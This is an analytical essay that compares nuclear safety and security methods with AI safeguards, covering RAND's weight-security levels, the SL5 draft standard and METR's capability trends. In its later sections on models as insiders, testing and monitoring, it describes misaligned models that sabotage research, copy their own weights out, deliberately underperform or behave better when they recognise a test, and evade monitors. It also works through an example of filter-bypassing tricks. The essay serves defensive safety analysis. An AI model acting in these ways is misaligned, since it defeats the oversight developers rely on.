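The accident at Three Mile Island is a fair test of the objection because a list of design-basis accidents proved inadequate there. Engineers had prepared for much larger leaks, but not for operators misreading the water level and turning off the emergency cooling. Touzet and colleagues describe a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict.

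A better method already existed in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first to apply probabilistic analysis systematically to reactor accidents. The study used event trees, which start from something going wrong and branch at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. It combined these with fault trees, which start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

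An event tree for a small leak shows what the method adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a leak happens once in 100 years of operation, that the emergency cooling then fails to start one time in 1,000, and that when it does start, the operators wrongly turn it off one time in 100.

- Leak, and the cooling never starts: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years.
- Leak, the cooling starts, and the operators stop it: 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years.

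The second sequence is ten times as frequent as the first, yet a pass-or-fail test that assumes the cooling keeps running once started would leave it out. The tree also shows that money would be better spent here on a clearer water gauge than on a more reliable pump.

Probabilistic analysis became much more influential after the accident, but regulators kept the list alongside it, even though the list had failed. Modern probabilistic studies cover thousands of accident sequences. They estimate how often the core would be damaged, how likely the containment would then be to fail, and how the release would affect people and the environment.

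AI developers could adopt part of the same solution. For a person to get a model's help with a weapon, the request has to get past an input filter (a 10 per cent chance), the model has to comply (20 per cent), the answer has to get past an output filter (10 per cent), and account monitoring has to miss the exchange (50 per cent). The person succeeds one time in 1,000 if these steps are independent, but one time in 125 if a trick that beats the input filter also beats the output filter 80 per cent of the time. Testers can measure most of these rates for known kinds of request, and the tree can include human mistakes, such as a reviewer ignoring an alert.

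Touzet and colleagues also recommend a method that looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. An analyst lists everyone and everything that controls the system and asks what would happen if each control action were missing, badly timed or stopped too soon. Three Mile Island fits the last case quite well, although that is easy to see in hindsight. At an AI company, the method might reveal that an automatic check can approve a disguised request before the person who can override the check has seen the request.

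This repair covers only combinations of parts that someone has listed. That limit follows from how the trees work, though Touzet and colleagues do not put it this way. The accident at Three Mile Island was an unexpected combination of familiar parts. If a plant has 20 parts that can each either work or fail, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a computer can check them all. If there is a 21st part that nobody has listed, the number doubles, and the analysis misses every combination in which that part fails. A reactor rarely gains a new part unless an engineer installs it, but a new AI model may have an ability that its developer did not know it was adding, and rearranging the old tree will not reveal it.

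### Limiting what a model can reach

A developer might answer that it doesn't need to predict a model's behaviour if it controls what the model can affect. The envelope would then describe the model's access, permissions and outputs, but not its inner workings. The simple guard on a self-driving car works this way.

Listing permitted actions instead of dangerous ones suits an office assistant that arranges meetings. Its owner lets it read staff calendars and propose times, and blocks everything else. The assistant might form any number of strange plans, but it can only do those two things, so the owner doesn't need an endless list of forbidden actions. This approach also partly answers the objection that nobody can test a catastrophe, because an engineer doesn't need to create a dangerous assistant to check that this one has no way to send an email.

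Anthropic's policy contains several measures of this kind, none of which requires knowing why a model might misbehave. Anthropic plans to exempt trusted users from some filters. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, it expects a good safety argument to include dividing internal systems into compartments, restricting what the models can do and reviewing the code they write. At the policy's highest threshold, it recommends that the whole industry apply such controls to people too, including chief executives.

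The reply is weaker when the permitted output can itself cause harm. A chatbot with no access to other systems can still give a person dangerous advice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ sequences of 200 words, and although most are gibberish, far too many remain for anyone to list the safe ones. The developer has to judge what each message means, so it again needs some idea of which content is dangerous. Computer code is similar, because a program that a model writes may later run with permissions the model never had.

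Permissions can also combine in unintended ways. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not contact outsiders, while another can publish web pages but not read those files. If both can write to the same folder, together they can publish the files, even though an access list with a separate entry for each agent would look safe.

The boundary is also usually software, which has flaws. A model as capable as Astra may be able to get through a barrier that contained its predecessor, so the envelope still depends on the model's capability. Physically disconnecting the computer is more robust, but the most valuable uses need it connected. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, including models that could influence how their successors are trained.

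Limits on access therefore work best for narrow tasks, where a developer can name everything the model needs. This is a reason to split a broad job into several narrow ones where possible. For a general assistant or an automated researcher, access limits reduce the number of dangerous events to foresee, but many remain.

### A limit on total risk

The critics' first alternative to a list is to estimate total risk and compare it with a limit. Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how often its tests miss something and how much remaining risk it would accept. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the result and a regulator compares it with a limit set in advance.

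Other industries already list dangerous events in advance. *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's rule for commercial space launches, which limits the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast to 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. Launch companies can estimate the expected casualties because they know roughly how rockets break up and where people live.

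For AI, Touzet and colleagues cite a simple formula from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these are 50, 10 and 2 per cent, the risk is one in 1,000. The hard part is estimating these percentages. Touzet and colleagues describe one attempt, by Murray, who showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This at least connects a test score to a real-world event, but it relies on the experts' judgment, and nobody has yet validated such a link for catastrophic harm.

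When experts disagree widely, whether a model passes can depend on how the regulator combines their estimates. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000, half the experts put the risk at one in 100, and the other half put it at one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 200, five times the limit. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimates, is one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, so the model would pass. The regulator would have to choose the method before seeing the estimates.

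The method also has the listing problem, because analysts calculate the total by adding up scenarios. Touzet and colleagues accept that foreseeing every sequence is very difficult for a general-purpose technology, and advise analysts to concentrate on those that contribute most. Collman and colleagues would add a figure for everything unforeseen, even if it is a guess. Past surprises could provide a rough check. If 3 of a developer's last 20 serious incidents were of a kind not on its list, the developer should not assume that unlisted dangers contribute almost nothing. But a count of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about the size of a catastrophe.

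One objection is that developers would be making the numbers up. Collman and colleagues answer that publishing them would let other people find the mistakes. This is a good reason to publish an estimate, because others can then ask a developer why it puts unlisted risk at 0.01 per cent, but it is a weaker reason to use the estimate to decide whether a model passes. Setting a limit also requires society to put a number on tolerable risk, which Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave to policymakers.

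*Certified Safe* suggests that regulators might not need precise risk figures if they require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach applies only when the risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level, so someone would still need to estimate roughly how high the risk could be.

### Provable guarantees

Touzet and colleagues expect risk estimates to become less useful as models become more capable, because models may deliberately underperform in tests and existing tests may become too easy to measure new abilities. They suspect this will happen at about the level of capability where society most needs firm guarantees, so they consider research into provably safe systems urgent. They also see promise in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

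Their demand for a probability of zero is stricter than the standards of the industries they studied. The take-off rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive the failure of one engine, but not that it will never crash. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest of their examples. It certifies a submarine only on evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, so it does not accept probability estimates. Even so, its stated aim is "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull stays watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding.

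Submarine engineers use probabilities for some new technologies that lack a verified record, such as lithium-ion batteries. AI is more like the batteries than the hull in this respect. Guarantees are still desirable, but this practice suggests that even an industry with very strict standards has to estimate risks while it gathers the evidence for something better.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what must not happen. Engineers can specify that a program must never open a network connection, and in some cases they can prove that it never will. To prove that a model will never help to cause an epidemic, somebody would have to define "help" mathematically and describe how people, laboratories and pathogens behave. Better automated provers would speed up the proof, but if that description were wrong, even a valid proof would leave the public unprotected.

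Proofs about the boundary around a model therefore look more achievable than proofs about everything the model might do. For example, a developer could try to prove that the software separating two agents never lets one read the other's files. Touzet and colleagues want research on provable components as well as whole architectures.

### Halting development

Collman and colleagues want developers to stop any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. Unlike every other proposal here, halting doesn't require a complete list of what a model might do, because a model that nobody trains cannot have unexpected abilities. But a halt to training would leave existing models in use, along with any undiscovered dangers in them.

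The rule for when to halt still depends on an estimate of the risk. Collman and colleagues think this research is very likely to cause an extinction-level disaster, so they find it easy to weigh the risk against the benefits. Somebody who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and expects AI to cure major diseases could apply the same rule and continue the research. To agree on whether to halt, they would first have to agree on the size of the risk, including the risk from events that neither can list.

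Developers' promises to halt development have been weak. Collman and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework restricted work on models with a critical level of risk but allowed "safety-enhancing development" to continue. They think this exception might cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. They also note that Anthropic removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

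Anthropic now argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider pausing in some circumstances, but it no longer promises to meet its recommendations for the whole industry even if competitors do not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concludes that honesty about such constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That seems a fair judgment of the policy, but without a firm commitment to pause, a reliable halt would have to come from outside the company.

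An outside authority would need to know whether every developer had stopped. *Certified Safe* rates the chance of detecting secret training of the largest models as fairly good, because such training takes enormous numbers of chips. It suggests that governments could require reports on large data centres, make cloud companies identify their customers and send inspectors. It rates the chance of detecting a company's secret use of a finished model inside its own offices as much lower, because inspectors may find little to see there, and it recommends protecting employees who report such use. A halt would also need a regulator with the power to order it and some agreement among the countries where developers work. Without that agreement, a regulator might be able to stop the next model from being trained in its own country but not abroad.

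## Can safeguards be built against an adversary that adapts?

Attackers can find out what a site has prepared for and do something else, whereas a flood or a broken pipe behaves the same way whether or not it is on the list of design-basis events.

Suppose a building has three routes in, and an intruder succeeds 1 per cent of the time by the first, 5 per cent by the second and 20 per cent by the third. If intruders chose at random, about 9 per cent would succeed. Intruders who know the building all choose the third route, so 20 per cent succeed. If the owner strengthens the third route until only 2 per cent get through, the average over the three falls below 3 per cent, but informed intruders switch to the second route and still succeed 5 per cent of the time. Security planners therefore have to look for the weakest route, and an average of past attempts can mislead them.

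### Describing an attacker

A design basis threat describes what attackers can do but not how often they attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, gives governments the main responsibility for writing one. Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know in a national threat assessment, and one authority turns this into a design basis threat. Each site's operator then works out how such attackers might get in and designs protection to stop them.

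The guidance lists twenty attributes to consider, including the attackers' motives, numbers, weapons, funding, computer skills, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. The authority should not combine the worst value of each, because the result has to be a group that could exist. For example, a team might carry enough explosives to breach a thick wall, or move fast enough to outrun the guards, but perhaps not both.

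Officials consider how likely various attacks are when they review intelligence, but the IAEA's model threat statement has no entry for a yearly probability. While a flood planner with too little data struggles to choose the height of a wall, the IAEA treats poor data as a reason to consider writing a design basis threat, even for sites where an attack would do less damage.

Some of its advice is meant to prevent wishful thinking. Officials should include credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, and should hesitate to leave out a highly capable group merely because it seems to have no motive. They should also ignore a site's existing defences when they decide which attackers to include. Otherwise they might leave out attackers whom a fence already stops, and the operator might then remove the fence because the threat statement doesn't include those attackers.

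Finally, the authority may adjust the attackers' assumed capabilities for policy reasons. It tends to assume stronger attackers out of caution, but may assume weaker ones if it is concerned about cost. A design basis threat is therefore partly a judgment about attackers and partly a decision about how much protection to demand.

The public American version of the design basis threat is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It describes attackers who have military skills, know which equipment to destroy and are willing to kill or die. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. It gives no numbers, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds details such as the size of the attacking force.

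The NRC tests a plant's security with mock attacks. A professional team tries to reach vital equipment, using no more people, explosives or weapons than the design basis threat allows, and the plant passes if its guards keep the team from disabling that equipment. These limits are fixed, like those in the coolant pipe calculation, but a human team can look for the weak point of a particular site.

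### The revision after September 2001

The NRC added vehicle bombs to its design-basis threat after the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle break-in at a nuclear site the same year. It revised the threat again in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC chose the attackers in the revised threat.

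The NRC's staff relied heavily on past attacks. They set the number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number because the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it struck. They based the size of the truck bomb on earlier truck bombs. They set the load each attacker could carry using professional judgment about how much heavy equipment would slow a person down. They recommended leaving out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites.

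A design basis threat therefore doesn't require a stable rate of attacks, but its writers still use history to judge what attackers can do. The staff reviewed the threat every six months, yet both revisions that GAO describes came after attacks had shown the old version was too weak. Frequent review helps only if reviewers are willing to act on abilities that nobody has yet used against them.

The staff showed a draft to the nuclear industry. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected that protection against one weapon would cost each site up to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also thought the truck bomb was too large, partly because some sites did not have enough land to keep a vehicle far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons from the draft. The NRC's commissioners,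 who make its final decisions by majority vote, later removed two more, although the staff had good evidence for both. Investigators had found one in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

NRC officials said the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but it found that the process created the appearance of industry influence because the same staff were judging the threat and hearing the industry's complaints at the same time. It also criticised the commissioners for having no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face. The NRC replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations,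 the agency took the job of collecting comments away from the threat staff until they had given managers a first assessment.

Cost is a legitimate reason to leave an attacker out of a threat description, but officials should say when it is the reason. If they write that attackers will not have a certain weapon when the real reason is that the defence is too expensive, the police and the army may not prepare for the weapon either. The same problem could arise at an AI company that writes its own threat description, since the people who judge the attackers may answer to the people who pay for the defences. The company could easily copy GAO's remedy of separating the two jobs.

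### Attackers beyond the design basis

The IAEA says that above a certain level of adversary ability, the main responsibility passes from the operator to the state, although the operator may still have to help. The United States drew a similar line before it had a design basis threat. The NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require plant owners to design against an attack by an enemy of the country, whether a foreign government or anyone else. NRC officials told GAO that the rule was written with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

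In 2003 the commissioners did not use this rule to excuse plants from defending against groups such as al-Qaeda. But they decided that private guards cannot be expected to stop every attack, and they left attacks from the air mainly to the federal government. The revised threat therefore did not include deliberate aircraft crashes like those of September 2001. Plants still had to take readily available steps to limit the damage from a crash, and the NRC worked with the aviation authorities to keep aircraft from reaching the plants.

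The line can also move for reasons other than a change in the attackers. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from June, would loosen many security requirements and save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies. UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the proposal would let plant owners dismiss their armed guards and rely on the local police. The group also objects that the NRC has abolished the security office it created after 2001, where the threat assessment staff had worked.

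An operator can safely be allowed to ignore a threat as "beyond design basis" only if someone else is ready for it. Under the proposal, the police would need to know that responding was their job, train for it and be able to arrive in time.

### RAND's levels for model weights

AI developers have a version of this method for protecting model weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. It then listed ways of stealing weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. RAND included an attack if there was evidence that it had succeeded somewhere, or if enough experts thought it likely or knew of secret cases.

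The resulting scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts sometimes disagreed considerably. The scores describe what attackers can do without estimating how often they will try, so using the scores does not depend on a stationary hazard. RAND also warns that its categories are points along a continuum, not separate kinds of attacker.

Five security levels correspond to the categories. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, explains two of them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nevo writes that Level 2 would stop professional opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders, while Level 5 should help to protect a model from the most capable states. Nevo criticised Google for planning Level 2 security for models that could help cause mass casualties. Google's current recommendation, Level 2+, still does not cover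 attacks by states.

RAND concentrated on weights because they hold most of what is expensive about a model in one set of files. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND estimated that someone with its weights could produce roughly 750 words for less than half a cent. The thief could also run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Nobody can recover weights once copies are circulating, and RAND reports that at least one model among the most capable of its time has leaked this way.

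The study leaves out sabotage, misuse through ordinary customer accounts and anything that governments might do. Its levels therefore cover only one event, the theft of weights. A company could reach Level 5 and still sell customers access to a model that gives dangerous advice.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into a list of requirements. It is a preliminary draft, written in March at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft assumes an operation comparable to one by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers may spend years and up to $1 billion on it, and they can use access to other systems that a state has built up over decades.

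The draft is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept much stricter isolation. The task force wants companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

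It requires a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. The rooms need shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present. Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one should not expose the data.

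One requirement is that each enclave must have a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. This limit resembles the fuel inventory that early reactor designers used to bound an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is 100,000 bits per second. Copying the weights out would take 160 million seconds, or about five years, no matter how good the attacker's software was.

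The limit works only while the weights are large. If an equally capable successor took up a tenth of the space, copying it would take six months. The limit also doesn't protect smaller secrets, such as a model's design, which RAND notes an engineer could memorize. But unlike with most AI safeguards, engineers can calculate this limit in advance and check the size of each new model against it.

The table compares the draft with the American nuclear rules.

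| | American nuclear plants | Draft Security Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the attackers | The regulator, after hearing from industry and others | A nonprofit task force that includes AI companies' security staff |
| Main attackers | A trained, armed group, possibly with inside help | A state's top-priority operation |
| Numbers | Secret | Public |
| What needs protecting | Equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and material for weapons | Weights, research secrets, and data going into and out of the models |
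| Legal force | Binding | None |

The task force leaves three large questions open. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect data that an enemy has planted to corrupt a model. The task force says the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The third is whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites. If it can't, companies may have to move large amounts of data between buildings on physical drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

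AI chip security is another gap. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the surrounding computer or has physical possession of the chip, but the threat models for current commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

The draft thus describes an attacker that no company yet knows how to stop. This is like specifying the size of a reactor's pipe break before anyone has built adequate emergency cooling. The description is still useful because companies can use it to see which defenses are missing and have time to work on them. It would be misleading only if a company cited the standard as proof that its weights were already safe from states.

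### Why companies need governments

The draft's vetting scheme is meant to imitate government security clearances, and the task force says that companies may need actual clearances, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Nevo thinks no existing data centre can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a determined state. Nevo proposes a set of government-owned facilities costing tens of billions of dollars, with intelligence agencies staging realistic attacks on important AI systems every three months.

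The argument for public money is that companies would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and that if only one company spent heavily on security, it would fall behind its competitors. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise conclude that states pose threats that no single company can handle. They asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank possible measures by importance, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked highest. Deterrence has no equivalent in flood planning, because floods do not respond to incentives.

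These sources are not fully independent. Nevo is an author of the RAND study, the essay and the ranking. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. Nuclear security provides further support for government help. The IAEA arrived at a similar division of labour for nuclear sites, where private guards also cannot match an army.

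AI companies would nevertheless find that division hard to copy. If a foreign army attacked a reactor, the government would know at once and would treat it as an act of war. Foreign intelligence services steal secrets in peacetime, and a victim may not notice for months. A nuclear plant's operator can leave an invasion to the armed forces with some confidence that they are preparing for one. An AI developer that leaves state hackers out of its security planning has less reason to assume that anyone else is stopping them. The EU's Code of Practice at least makes developers name the attackers they plan for, which would show a government which others it has to deal with itself.

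### Attackers who gain from the same progress

An AI developer's own models can make its attackers stronger, a problem that nuclear planners never had to consider because a reactor does not do this. Nevo expects models to help attackers with fewer resources, and expects attackers to adopt them faster, because defenders have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and install it on critical systems without breaking anything. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so either side could gain the advantage.

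This affects how a developer should word its envelope. Suppose it plans for a criminal group of ten experts, and a new model then lets each expert do the work of five. The group still fits the description, but it can now do the work of 50. The Level 5 draft avoids part of this problem by assuming an operation "comparable to" 1,000 experts, which specifies what the attackers can achieve rather than how many there are. A new model wouldn't change that threat, but it might let smaller groups reach it, so the developer would have to keep reassessing who could mount an attack of that size.

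Some of the limits the NRC relied on would also weaken. Its staff thought a large terrorist cell would be easier to detect than a small one. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a group of 5 has a 23 per cent chance of exposure and a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance. Five people who use AI agents to do the work of the other fifteen may still face a risk close to 23 per cent. A company that supplies the agents and monitors its customers might also expose them, but they would avoid that risk by running a model on their own computers.

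Truck bombs and backpacks also have physical limits. A person can carry only so much weight, and that figure has not changed since 2003. Nobody has a similar figure for how skilled a hacker will be with next year's model. The IAEA's method can handle this in principle, since officials who use it must judge how attackers' abilities might change. For AI, this means forecasting progress in AI itself, and the developers best placed to do that also have to pay for the protection.

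### Attacks that work in many places at once

An armed group that wants to attack ten nuclear plants needs roughly ten times the people and equipment, and each plant has a different layout. By contrast, attackers who find a software flaw can use it wherever that software runs. Suppose finding a flaw costs $5 million and each use costs $10,000. One attack costs about $5 million, but 100 attacks cost $6 million, or $60,000 each. An owner who judged the threat by what attackers would spend to attack the owner's system alone would greatly underestimate it.

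Likewise, a trick that gets past an AI model's safeguards may take great skill to find but none to use once someone has described it. A developer whose envelope includes only amateurs therefore can't assume that their attacks will be amateurish. This is a reason to set the envelope by the best method an amateur could get from someone else, although none of the nuclear or AI security guidance described here is worded that way.

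Defenders can also copy their improvements. An AI developer that controls its model can update a filter for all its users at once, whereas a nuclear operator has to pour concrete at every site to strengthen its barriers. How well this works depends on whether the developer notices a new attack method before many people use it. Updates don't protect against someone who has already stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without them.

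Using different kinds of protection reduces the damage from copied attacks. For example, if encryption devices came from two suppliers, attackers would have to find a separate flaw in each. This does not help much if both suppliers built their devices from the same code.

### When the model is the insider

Nuclear rules have long assumed that an insider may help the attackers. The industry told the NRC in 2003 that defending against a violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The commissioners kept the insider in the threat that plants must defend against, but allowed plants to reduce the likelihood of such an insider through background checks, drug tests, psychological assessments and yearly reviews by supervisors. These measures depend on most employees being loyal and on the plant being able to find the few who are not.

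A misaligned model could do damage from inside an AI company, because the company's models write code, run experiments and may help to train their successors. Thiergart and colleagues list models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves elsewhere as a distinct form of insider threat. They say that defences against states would overlap substantially with defences against such models, but they leave measures specific to misaligned models to a later version. Gekker and colleagues want developers to study the possibility that an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, and their experts ranked this among the ten most cost-effective projects.

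A physical limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model itself is trying to move the weights. The draft also has AI-generated experiments run in confined environments with few privileges, away from the weights. But the nuclear comparison is strained here, because a model might take part in its own theft, which plutonium cannot do. The company may also rely on the model to do some of its work, and it would lose much of the model's value by locking it away from all useful tasks.

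Personnel checks do not transfer easily to AI models either. Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action works because it is unlikely that both are disloyal. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, both are disloyal one time in 10,000. Two copies of a model share weights, so if one has a harmful goal, the other probably does too. If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of having such a goal, the chance that both have it is still close to 1 per cent. The Level 5 draft avoids relying on models alone by requiring at least one person with the highest clearance to help approve any operation on the weights.

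A developer could try to fill in the IAEA's list of attributes for its own model. It knows what access the model has, and it can test the model to estimate its skills and its knowledge of the company's systems. Motive is harder, because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights. A cautious approach, based on the IAEA's advice about capable groups with no apparent motive, is to assume that the model is hostile, whatever it seems to want, and ask whether the protection would still hold. This is an inference from guidance about people, but it lets the developer test its protection without settling what the model intends.

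The tests can give misleading results if those being tested know about them. At one mock attack on a nuclear site, GAO saw a lapse in secrecy that may have warned the guards, so they may have performed better than they would have in a real attack. An AI model that recognises a test could likewise behave better than usual. Keeping the test plan secret isn't enough to prevent this, because the model may work out from the test itself that it is being tested.

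Monitoring is the other main protection, and it is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee. One reason is that they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. The institute found that no other method can yet fully replace that written reasoning. A developer therefore has to measure how much its monitor can still detect each time it builds a more capable model.

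## Can the envelope be revised as fast as the models change?

A developer that re-tests its monitor for every new model is revising its envelope. Whether revision can keep up depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs to build each kind of protection.

### How fast models are improving

The most widely quoted measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as quickly as they can. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*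 reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months in its original data from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and Trout and colleagues put it at roughly four months.

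The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the faster rate. One reason for the wide range is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that readings above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

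The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more secure than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

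*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

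Pretraining loss is a more basic measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. In that fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

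The bend has less dramatic possible explanations. OpenAI reportedly had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived all at once when the company solved the problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and that a change in how its models split text into pieces may have distorted the comparison. Two broader capability indices show no matching bend. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

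A planner also needs to know how well anyone can predict the next step. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March that forecast already looked much too low.

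Forecasts for 2025 had been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecaster was almost exactly right about FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The largest error was about a dangerous ability, which is awkward for anyone setting a design basis.

### Why none of these is a unit of hazard

As with training compute, nobody has an agreed way to convert a time horizon, a loss or a forecast into a probability of harm.

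Equal proportional increases in time horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

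Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly better than GPT-4's, though nearly three years separated the two models. A developer that set its safeguards by loss alone would have seen little reason to revise them in that time.

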